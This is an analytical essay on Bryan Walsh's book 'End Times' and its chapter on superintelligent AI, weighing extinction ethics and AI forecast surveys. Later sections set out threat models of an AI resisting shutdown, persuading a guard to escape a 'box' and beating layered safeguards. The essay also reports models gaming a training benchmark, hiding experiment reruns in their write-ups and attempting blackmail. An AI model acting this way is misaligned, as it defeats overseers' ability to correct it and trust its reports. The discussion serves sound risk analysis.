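# Bryan Walsh's "End Times" (2019) and its chapter on superintelligent AI

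## The book, its eight threats and its case for caring about extinction

*End Times: A Brief Guide to the End of the World* is a 2019 book by the American journalist Bryan Walsh about how humanity might go extinct. It covers eight threats, some natural and some human-made, and Walsh sets out how likely each one is, what it would do and what people could do about it. The seventh is artificial intelligence (AI). Walsh treats it differently from the rest because he suspects that the dangerous kind of AI may be impossible to build, and doubts that anyone could control it if it were built.

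Walsh graduated from Princeton in 2001 and spent more than 15 years at *Time* as a foreign correspondent, reporter and editor. He covered SARS in Hong Kong and avian flu in Southeast Asia, then climate change for years. He said in International Policy Digest's *Q&A with ‘End Times’ Author Bryan Walsh* that those assignments led him directly to the book. When Hachette Books published it in August 2019, he was editing OneZero, the science publication of the website Medium.

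According to Science News' *‘End Times’ explores the catastrophic events that could kill us all*, Walsh visited scientists in their labs, read research studies and spent a night at an observatory near Tucson with astronomers who track asteroids. Publishers Weekly's *End Times* (2019) noted that his interviewees ranged from geologists and biologists to a moral philosopher. Literary Hub published a long extract from the AI chapter, with Hachette's permission, as *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*. Walsh also discussed all eight threats in a podcast interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, sometimes more bluntly than in print.

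The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally defined an existential risk, in *Existential Risks* (2002), as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, however terrible, would not count, because humanity could recover from it. Walsh uses "existential" more narrowly in the Princeton interview, to mean a catastrophe that causes human extinction "or something very close to it".

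The AI chapter uses two more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. In the excerpt, Walsh uses Bostrom's comparison of a machine that exceeds us as Einstein exceeded a mouse.

### The eight threats

The first threat is asteroids. Science News put the yearly chance of a strike by one as long as Central Park at 0.000005 percent, or one in 20 million, which is one in 200,000 over a century. Scientific American's *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse* gave the same odds per century for a three-kilometre object, which it estimated would kill a quarter of humanity. It put the odds of a strike by a ten-kilometre "species ender" at one in a million per century.

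Supervolcanoes erupt far more often. Walsh told Princeton Alumni Weekly that eruptions at the top of the eight-step explosivity scale come every 20,000 or 30,000 years. That is a chance of between one in 200 and one in 300 per century, at least several hundred times the asteroid figure. Most of the deaths would come afterwards, when sulphur and soot dimmed the sky and harvests failed. But an eruption need not cause human extinction. People survived when Toba, in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago, although some researchers think it nearly wiped them out.

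The book then turns to human-made dangers, starting with nuclear war. Walsh dates these dangers from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945. He worries less about a deliberate attack than about a computer error or an escalating crisis starting a war, followed by a nuclear winter. He considers climate change an existential threat only if people do almost nothing about emissions and the climate responds in the worst way scientists think possible. He expects even much milder climate change to do harm, partly by making pandemics and wars more likely.

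Infectious disease has killed more people than anything else in history, according to a passage in Open Letters Review's *End Times by Bryan Walsh*, but Walsh doubts that a natural germ could kill everyone. Ebola is deadly but spreads poorly, while measles spreads easily but seldom kills. Gene editing and synthetic biology might remove that trade-off by letting someone build a virus that is both contagious and lethal. The tools are getting cheaper, as computers did, so terrorists or careless laboratories could one day do what only states can do now.

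On AI, Walsh said in the same interview, before he discussed aliens, that he knew the other threats were real but that this one "might be impossible". The eighth threat is extraterrestrial intelligence. Walsh worries that visitors capable of interstellar travel could easily destroy us, even by accident. He also worries that if astronomers find only dead civilisations, or no sign of living ones where there ought to be many, that may be a sign that technological species tend to destroy themselves.

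In another chapter, on survival, Walsh concentrates on food, because impacts, supereruptions and nuclear war would all cause a winter in which crops fail. He says stockpiles would not be enough, since feeding the survivors that way would take a stack of food reaching to the moon and back 40 times. He looks instead at mushrooms grown on dead trees, insects, rats, and bacteria fed on natural gas. He also describes refuges in which about 5,000 people would live for a year at a time, ready to restart civilisation. He is unconvinced by Mars as a refuge, since the Earth would have to be in a very bad state before space became the better place to live.

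Walsh ranked the threats loosely in the Princeton interview. He worries least about asteroids. He said that if the world ended during the conversation, nuclear war would probably be the cause. Biotechnology worries him most for the years ahead, and AI has no fixed place because its rank depends on whether AGI is possible. This ordering mixes present likelihood, future trend and how much people can do about each threat, so it is hard to turn into odds. Other lists differ. Bostrom, ranking sudden extinctions by probability in 2002, put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. He put first the misuse of nanotechnology, which has no chapter in Walsh's book.

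### Asteroids as the manageable case

Walsh starts with asteroids because they show what competent management of such a risk looks like. The first job is to find them. In the 1990s NASA began a programme called Spaceguard to catalogue the larger objects near Earth, and by 2019, Walsh told International Policy Digest, astronomers had found more than 90 percent of those over a kilometre wide. The second job is to track them. Asteroids' orbits follow known laws, so astronomers can calculate their positions decades ahead. The third is to deflect any that threaten Earth. Walsh compares an asteroid and the Earth to two cars merging on a highway. Nobody can slow the Earth, but a laser, a nuclear explosion or a ramming spacecraft might slow the asteroid enough to avoid a collision.

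Asteroid deflection was still a plan when the book came out. To test it, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Dimorphos is a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos, and poses no threat to Earth. NASA (2022) confirmed that the impact had changed the asteroid's motion. DW's *NASA says it succeeded in altering asteroid's orbit* reported that Dimorphos now took 11 hours and 23 minutes to complete an orbit, down from 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA had aimed for a change of at least 73 seconds, as *NASA's DART impact changed asteroid's orbit forever in planetary defense test* reported, and its scientists had hoped for about ten minutes.

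Europe's Hera probe has since reached the site and found a crater the size of a stadium, described in ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). A picture published in December, ESA's *Hera’s asteroid shows its crater face* (2026), shows that the collision flattened one entire side of the asteroid. How an asteroid breaks up affects its deflection, because debris flying off one way pushes the asteroid the other way.

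So the technique works on a small body. An asteroid several kilometres wide has thousands of times the mass of Dimorphos, and the same impact would barely change its speed. Either astronomers would need to find it many years ahead, so that a tiny change in speed could add up to a miss, or the impact would need to be much harder.

It is less clear how far the model applies to the other chapters. Walsh says asteroids are predictable in a way no other threat is. Defenses against them can also be tested, as DART did on a harmless asteroid. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks because nobody is left to learn from the error, but he noted that we can learn something about large impacts from small ones. Nobody profits from an asteroid, whereas Walsh said in the Princeton interview that countries and companies compete over AI because the prize is so great, and he saw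 nothing likely to make them stop.

### The argument from future lives

Why should extinction matter more than any other disaster that kills billions? Walsh takes his answer from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Parfit held that the second is many times worse, because it also prevents every life that would have come later. The thought was in the air already. As The New York Review of Books recounts, the writer Jonathan Schell had called human self-destruction "a death in the cradle". The argument has three premises:

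1. Extinction would prevent all future human lives, and there could be enormously many of them.
2. Those lives count morally, although nobody is living them yet.
3. When the possible loss is large enough, even a small probability of it deserves serious effort.

The first half of premise 1 is true by definition, but the second half is a forecast. Walsh told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the loss from extinction would include not just the 7.7 billion people then alive but tens or hundreds of billions more. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a much higher figure, a low-range estimate of 10^16 future people even if humanity never leaves the Earth. All such totals assume that humanity will last a long time once it gets past the present danger. If the chance of catastrophe instead stays at a fixed value r in every century, the expected wait for a catastrophe is 1/r centuries. The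 philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk for the next century at one in six, and a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that a more sceptical reader could arrive at one in 1,000. If these risks stayed constant, humanity could expect to last about six centuries on Ord's figure and about a thousand centuries on the other. So anyone who thinks the present is very dangerous must also think the danger will fall, or extinction would not take away much of a future. Ord thinks it can fall, but this is a large extra assumption.

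The first of two different objections to premise 2 is that distance in time reduces value. Economists apply a discount rate, dividing a loss t years away by (1 + r)^t, where r is now the yearly rate. Walsh (2019) gives examples in *Why Your Brain Can’t Process Climate Change*, an article he adapted from the book. At 5 percent, preventing $87 trillion of damage, the size of the world economy in 2019, is worth about $2,200 today if the damage is 500 years away and 13 cents if it is 700 years away. At the 7 percent that the Trump administration was then using for climate damage, the 500-year figure falls to about 18 cents. In Parfit's example, at 5 percent, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

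Few people will accept discounting deaths this way, and Walsh's position here is sound. There are good reasons to discount money, which can earn interest, and harms that may never happen. But Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn't Into the Future* observes that whether to discount a life merely because it comes later is a question of values that science cannot settle.

The other objection, that merely possible people have no claim on us, is more serious, and the arithmetic of discounting does not answer it. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born in 2300 lose nothing, because they never exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whose view Cremer and Kemp report, holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and not because it stops millions or billions of people from being born. Walsh's own analogy is open to this objection. In a passage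 that Open Letters Review quotes, he moves from our readiness to save a life in danger to a duty to protect the generations "who would take their turn on Earth". But a person in danger already exists and has something to lose. Extinction also differs from carbon emissions, which will harm people who are going to exist, because it would leave no future people to harm.

Parfit replied that large policies change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so within a few generations they change which people exist. If only harm to particular people counted, we could hardly object to ruining the climate for the 23rd century either, since the people living then would not exist without the policies that ruined it. Most people do object, which suggests that something else matters too. This doesn't show that creating more happy people is good, and philosophers still disagree about that.

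Walsh also reports an argument that avoids the dispute, though he does not present it that way. The New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler told him that much of what people do now makes sense only if others come after them; searching for a cure for cancer would lose most of its value if humanity were to die out in thirty years. On this view, extinction is bad for people who already exist, so the argument does not depend on counting possible people. It therefore cannot use their astronomical numbers to show how bad extinction would be.

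The size of those numbers matters in premise 3. With 100 billion future lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 100,000 lives on average. With 10^16 it saves ten billion, more than everyone now alive, and almost any effort to reduce the risk begins to look like a duty, however unlikely it is to succeed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that many people are reluctant to act on extremely small probabilities of extremely large gains, and that hard evidence about unprecedented events is scarce anyway. Walsh can justify asteroid defense without counting future lives. At the odds above, the average toll among people alive in 2019 is between 80 and 400 deaths a year, enough to justify a telescope survey and a test flight. Nobody has a comparable frequency from which to calculate an average toll for AI.

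Cremer and Kemp see a deeper problem in how researchers study existential risk. They first object to the definitions, arguing that "potential" has no meaning until someone says which futures are good. Bostrom's later work ties potential to advanced technology, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Walsh, because he means extinction or something near it, and Cremer and Kemp grant that most people would agree on avoiding that.

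Their second complaint applies better to the book. Researchers, they argue, look for a single hazard that could kill everyone, when real disasters spread through weak institutions and set off further disasters. This search favours speculative threats such as AI over well-measured ones such as climate change, because nobody can rule out a scenario involving a machine that hasn't been built. A book with one chapter per hazard encourages that habit, even though Walsh does say that a warmer world makes war and pandemics more likely. Bostrom had answered part of this complaint in advance by arguing that decisions have to rest on the best estimate available at the time, and that anyone who waits for a track record of extinctions will wait too long. His argument justifies taking AI seriously but not ranking it above or below biotechnology, and Cremer and Kemp seem to be right about that.

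### Why people neglect the risk

Walsh's first explanation for the neglect of extinction risks is that people have no experience of them. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody alive has seen an extinction-level event. He told International Policy Digest that people therefore treat "very unlikely" as if it meant zero. Bostrom suggested something similar in 2002.

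The second explanation is that people care less about the future, including their own, than about the present. Walsh describes brain scans in which the medial prefrontal cortex responds strongly when people think about themselves, less when they think about relatives and less again for strangers. It also responds less when they think about their future selves than about their present selves. Walsh reasons that if people see themselves at 70 as strangers, they will hardly make sacrifices for the unborn.

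The evidence is more mixed than that. Brosch (2018) scanned 36 people while they considered possible effects of climate change around 2030 and around 2080. Activity in a neighbouring part of the prefrontal cortex, which registers personal significance, was higher for the later date, but only in participants who put a high value on things beyond their own interests. The study was small, and participants thought about future events rather than their future selves. Still, it suggests that indifference to the far future varies with what people value and is not simply how brains work.

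Economic and political incentives can also explain the neglect of extinction risks. Bostrom pointed out that protection against extinction benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, so markets and individual countries will tend to provide too little. Future people cannot vote or lobby, and Scheffler remarked to Walsh that there is no "trans-temporal United Nations". Walsh acknowledges political polarisation and the oil industry's disinformation, but he names the human mind as the biggest obstacle to dealing with climate change. The history of asteroid detection gives some support to his emphasis on psychology. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter, and Walsh credits that widely followed collision with pushing governments to take the search for near-Earth objects seriously.

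## Whether and when superintelligence could arrive

Astronomers could watch a comet hit Jupiter, but nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, so Walsh has to make his case by argument. In the Literary Hub excerpt it runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence does not have to be biological, so a machine could in principle have it.
2. Researchers who worked out how to build an AGI might also be able to build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design, with each improvement helping it to make the next.
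3. The improvements could come so quickly that the program went from roughly human level to superintelligence before people could respond. Walsh calls this a "fast takeoff".
4. Nobody knows when any of this will happen, or whether it will.
5. That uncertainty is no excuse for dismissing a risk of this size.

Walsh does not predict that superintelligence will arrive. He argues that the risk deserves attention, which could be true even if he is wrong about the fast takeoff.

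### Intelligence outside the brain

Walsh sees no reason to assume that only evolution can produce intelligence. Brains tire after several hours and decline after a few decades, he writes, while computers work millions of times faster and never forget. He adds that a brain may store as little as one billion bits, barely enough for a smartphone. These comparisons don't prove much, because smartphones already exceed brains in speed and memory by his account but are less intelligent than people.

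Walsh also gives the case against superintelligence arriving. Scientists do not understand consciousness or why humans are intelligent in a way that no other animal seems to be, and something in the brain's biology may be impossible to copy. But his argument only requires a machine that performs well, whether or not it is conscious, and chess programs already beat grandmasters even though no one has settled what consciousness is.

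A more precise argument for impossibility comes from logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see that some of these statements are true, so human minds can do something no machine can. A reader used this argument in a comment on the computer scientist Cal Newport's 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. The reader was arguing against a machine that never errs and outdoes people at every problem, but a superintelligence in Walsh's sense could make mistakes and need help with a few problems. The argument also assumes that people can tell whether a formal system is consistent, and they are sometimes wrong about that.

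### What AlphaGo Zero did

Walsh credits the idea of a seed AI to the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The mathematician I. J. Good had made the central point in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual task too. Walsh writes that narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, has already achieved this recursive self-improvement. His example, which is weaker than he makes it sound, is AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

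*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network estimates which moves are promising in a given board position and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses those estimates to run 1,600 simulations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates more closely match the moves the search chose and the final result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

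So there was real feedback, and Silver and Hassabis (2017) could fairly write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program "becomes its own teacher". But DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm, chose the network's structure and supplied the rules of Go, so Walsh is not quite right that the program started out knowing nothing about the game. The program used the same algorithm throughout its 40-day run, and nothing it learned about Go could have helped it write a better one.

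Silver and colleagues also measured some improvements of the kind a seed AI would have to make. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one added more than 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 200-point lead gives the stronger player roughly a 75 percent chance of winning. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. People found both changes, but a seed AI would have to find such changes itself and use the gains from each to find the next.

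AlphaGo Zero does support Walsh on another point, that AI need not stop at human ability. After 36 hours of training it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and it went on improving well past the best human players. But it did so in a game with exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, conditions that research mostly lacks.

### AI that does AI research

When Walsh wrote the book, there was little evidence on whether AI would be good at improving AI, but now there is a fair amount. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute notes that "recursive self-improvement" usually means a process that needs no human.

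Some of this work changes how an AI learns, which AlphaGo Zero never did. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent about two days trying some 700 changes to the code for training a small language model. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training about 11 percent faster. In the test described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's model Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.828. It also gamed the test, so people had to regrade its work. A computer could score both tasks within minutes, which makes it easy to try many changes.

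So far, inventing a new method has been much harder for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each, cut them off from the internet and told them to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, effectively no improvement, according to the full report of the same name (Owen, 2026). Both models reran nearly identical experiments until luck made their methods look better, and their write-ups hid or played down the reruns. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still could not match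 its published results.

This comparison covered only one technique and was demanding, because Epoch measured the models against a human success that was good enough to publish. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed too. Still, a seed AI would have to make such discoveries repeatedly.

OpenAI has measured its agents' performance on more routine work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding jobs for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

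### How fast a takeoff could be

Walsh worries that a fast takeoff would leave no time to learn. He asks readers to imagine that the race for the atomic bomb had produced many thousands of missiles all at once. The world of 1983 had such arsenals, but also nearly four decades of experience and safeguards. Walsh doubts that the world of 1945 would have survived having them. Even the world of 1983 came close to disaster. That September, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

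The comparison shows why a fast takeoff would be worse than a slow one, but it gives no reason to expect a fast one, and the real arsenals took decades to build. The likelihood depends on how long each round of self-improvement would take. Suppose the first round takes a year and every later round takes q times as long as the one before it. If q is less than 1, any number of rounds will fit into 1/(1 − q) years, which is two years when q is 0.5. If improvements get harder to find at least as fast as the program gets better at finding them, q is 1 or more. The total time then has no limit, and progress may slow to a crawl. Nobody knows the value of q, and it need not stay the same from round to round.

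The work left to people also limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did a share f of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is less than twice as fast at 46 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate on tasks of a certain length, not a share of all research, so it can't simply go into this formula. But the arithmetic suggests why half-automated research speeds up only moderately, and why the pace could change abruptly once people have almost nothing left to do.

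So far, the evidence fits a gradual takeoff better than a sudden leap that surprises even an AI's creators. Hundreds of people are watching the process and publishing figures on it. That is only partly reassuring, since OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". The AI Security Institute warns that faster research could outpace efforts to assess risks and test safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. A three-year takeoff would be slow compared with the one Walsh imagines, but most legislatures would struggle to keep up with it.

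### The forecasts

Walsh cites forecasts from three people. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and computer scientist at Google, expected human-level AI by 2029 and something like superintelligence by 2045. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank invests heavily in AI, said 2047. Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", predicted in 1993 that it would come between 2005 and 2030.

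Walsh gives more weight to a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. He writes that they asked hundreds of experts for their "optimistic and pessimistic predictions" about AGI, and that the median answers were 2022 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom (2016) put the question a little differently in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asking each person for the years by which there would be a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent probability of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They approached 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies, a response rate of 31 percent. They also asked how likely it was that superintelligence would follow within two years, and within 30. The table gives the median answers.

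| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
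| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Walsh's "optimistic" date, 2022, is the year by which the median respondent thought there was a 10 percent chance that such a machine would exist. His "pessimistic" date, 2075, is the year for a 90 percent chance. He leaves out 2040, the year for a 50 percent chance, which weakens his own case because 2040 was only 21 years away when the book came out. His labels are also misleading. A reader who thinks optimists expected the machine by 2022 will conclude that they were wrong, but the median respondent thought it was unlikely by then. Nor is 2075 a pessimistic date, since respondents were almost sure the machine would exist by then. The real doubters answered "never". Seven people did so for the 50 percent year and 28 for the 90 percent year, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages.

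In the excerpt, Walsh also omits the survey answers about superintelligence, which bear directly on the fast takeoff he describes. The median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and the most-cited researchers gave 5 percent.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes the survey's sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while 72 had attended AGI conferences. This affects the dates only modestly, since the most-cited authors' 50 percent year was ten years later than the AGI group's. It matters more for the chance of superintelligence within 30 years, which the AGI group put at 90 percent and the most-cited authors at 50 percent. People who think the subject misguided may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus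 refused to answer and called the questionnaire "biased". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether skeptics had stayed away. They said they wanted to gauge opinion, not to make well-founded predictions. They also noted that AI forecasts tend to fall about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made, and the median in their own survey was 27 years ahead.

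Later surveys set a higher bar. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which was available when Walsh wrote, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and researchers gave this a 50 percent chance of happening within 45 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave it a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year earlier. AI Impacts ran the newer survey in October 2023 and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15 percent. Respondents asked instead about automating every occupation gave a 50 percent chance by 2116, although a machine that can do every task better should be able to do every job. Because the answer moves by 69 years with the wording, it doesn't tell us much about the date.

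Tests of current models indicate more directly how much is still missing. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on its staff's real work. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### Sceptics and analogies

Walsh presents the doubters' view fairly. He quotes Andrew Ng, a former head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, who said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, giving settlers decades to respond, so Ng's analogy works only if people would have similar warning about AI.

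Walsh had his own doubts. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2019 that a chess program can't say why it is playing chess, and would be helpless if someone set the room on fire. He said programs could not generalise their skills as even his two-year-old son could, and he thought self-driving cars would be arriving faster if AGI were within reach. These points are much weaker now. The models that OpenAI and Epoch tested move between coding, experiments and written reports, and even Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, mentions cars that drive through crowded city streets.

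Newport objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible. He argues that larger language models will not be enough and that many key inventions are still missing. He calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without technical detail. That is a fair complaint about Walsh's chapter, which gets from AGI to a seed AI with little more than an "if". It is less fair in 2026, when researchers can count which tasks AI agents complete. Epoch's test partly supports Newport, since AI is still bad at the kind of invention he says is missing. But DeepMind's researchers did not know in advance which strategies AlphaGo Zero would discover either, and they still had a procedure that found them. Not knowing how to build a superintelligence makes its arrival hard to predict, but does not show that it is far away.

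Walsh answers those who doubt superintelligence with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but not how often that happens. People rarely tell stories about the physicists who dismissed perpetual motion and were right. Walsh also gives an example of technology falling short of expectations, the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that we wanted flying cars and got 140 characters.

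He also borrows an analogy from Stephen Hawking, who wrote in 2014 that if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly tell them to call when they got here. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that superintelligence is coming but isn't worried because it is decades off. It doesn't answer Newport, who doubts that we have any sign it is coming.

### Acting without a date

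Walsh compares AI with climate change, which nobody should ignore just because scientists can't say exactly how severe it will be. But scientists have measured the warming and know its cause, whereas in 2019 it was an open question whether dangerous AI could exist at all.

His conclusion depends on whether preparation takes longer than the shortest wait that has a serious probability, so it does not need the comparison. If it takes 20 years to learn how to make a superintelligence safe, the work has to begin 20 years before the earliest plausible date, even if the most likely date is much later. On the survey's figures, there was a 10 percent chance of human-level machines by 2022, so 20 years of work starting in 2013 would already have been late.

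In 2019 it was reasonable to argue for spending modestly and keeping plans flexible, because nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works, so early preparation might be wasted. That argument is weaker now that there are capable agents to study. How much to spend is a harder question, because it depends on the probability of disaster as well as the date. Müller and Bostrom also asked their respondents how likely an "existential catastrophe" was, and the average answer ranged from 6 percent in the Greek association to 24 percent at the AGI conferences.

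## Why a superintelligence might be impossible to control and hard to align

A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe of that kind, Walsh thinks, without any ill will. In the Literary Hub excerpt he dismisses revenge and conquest as human motives that make no sense in a machine. He takes an AI to be an "optimization machine", which looks for the most efficient route to whatever goal its programmers gave it, and argues from there:

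1. An AI pursues the goal that people programmed into it.
2. It cannot reach that goal if it stops running, so it will stop anyone who tries to unplug it.
3. People may get in its way, or killing them all may be a slightly more efficient route to the goal. In either case it will try to remove them.
4. Because it is far more intelligent than people, it will succeed.

The first three steps concern a machine's motive to get rid of people, and the last concerns its power to do so. A machine might have either without the other.

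### Motive

An AI could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose it values only completing its task, at V, and expects someone to switch it off with probability p. If resisting would lose it c in value, it gains by resisting whenever pV is greater than c. V is large when the goal is vast, and c is small when the AI is very capable, so the reasoning applies best to the kind of machine Walsh fears. But it assumes that the AI gives no weight to what the person at the switch wants. An AI that also valued obeying an order to stop would have a reason to stop, so Walsh's claim that an AI will resist "whatever that goal is" is too strong.

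For the third step, Walsh gave Princeton Alumni Weekly the example of what people have done to other species. We don't dislike gorillas, but we have driven many species to extinction because we wanted their habitat. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a magazine review of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives more examples. An AI might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, give off too much waste heat, or make sure that nobody could build a rival. All of these require a very ambitious goal, which a program that books flights, for example, would not have.

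Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would have such goals. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, called the theoretical arguments inconclusive in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. She said it is hard to distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that follows learned rules of thumb that often achieve it. She also thought language models might not naturally pursue goals. But companies are trying to build "AI employees" that can carry out long tasks on their own, as The Argument points out, so it would be unwise to assume superintelligence will be a better chatbot with no goals of its own.

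### Power

Walsh argues, almost by definition, that a superintelligence that wanted to remove us would do it, because intelligence is the ability to use knowledge to achieve an objective. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. A hostile AI might have to steal a copy of itself from well-guarded computers, hide its plans from other programs that read its messages, and get into a secure biology laboratory. Inventing new weapons could require slow experiments, however intelligent the AI. It might also face billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, with reasons to stop it.

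The reviewer in The Argument replies from experience as a parent. A small child who wants to eat ice cream in peace might plan to trap a parent in a room, but the plan will fail because the child doesn't know what it takes to trap an adult. Our plans to contain a superintelligence would likewise have flaws we couldn't see. Even a perfect plan would work only if people followed it, and many people already copy long stretches of AI output and run it unsupervised on their own computers.

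This is a good answer to anyone who expects to outwit a superintelligence, but parents have the keys and the money as well as better plans, and an AI would have to acquire such advantages. The size of the gap in ability also matters a great deal. An AI that has to get past five independent safeguards will succeed about 3 percent of the time if it has an even chance at each, and 59 percent of the time if its chance at each is 90 percent. Even the weaker AI would have a 47 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, provided that nobody noticed the failures and improved the safeguards. So Kraus's defenses could work well against a moderately superhuman AI whose failures people catch, but they would do much less against one that exceeded us as we exceed mice, especially after a fast takeoff.

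Walsh expects "boxing" to fail as a defense. Boxing means keeping an AI cut off from the outside world except through a human go-between, much as a laboratory isolates a dangerous virus. He predicts that a superintelligence would use blackmail, flattery, greed or fear to persuade the go-between to connect it to the internet, and that nobody could stop it after that. He gives no evidence that everyone can be swayed in this way, but if many people guard the box, the AI has to persuade only one of them. According to The Argument, AI models have since tried to blackmail and coerce people, though with far less skill than Walsh imagines. Companies also routinely let AI agents act in the outside world, so the box he describes may never exist.

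### Wishes fulfilled as worded

Walsh thinks control would fail, so he puts his hope in giving the AI the right goal beforehand. The danger is that the AI could fulfill a goal as worded but in a way the person who set it did not want, which Bostrom calls perverse instantiation.

Walsh's main illustration is *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an idea he credits in the Princeton interview to Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Mickey Mouse wants a nap, so he casts a spell that makes a broom fill a cauldron, but he doesn't know how to end the spell. When he tries to destroy the broom, it carries on, because its only command is to fill the cauldron and it can't do that if it is destroyed. In the film the sorcerer comes back and puts things right, but Walsh says that with AI "there is no sorcerer here, it's only us".

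The excerpt adds four more cases. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and lost his food, his drink and his daughter. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. An AI told to solve a very hard mathematical problem might turn the planet and everything living on it into energy for its computations. In Bostrom's example, an AI running a paperclip factory is told to maximise production and turns the universe into paperclips.

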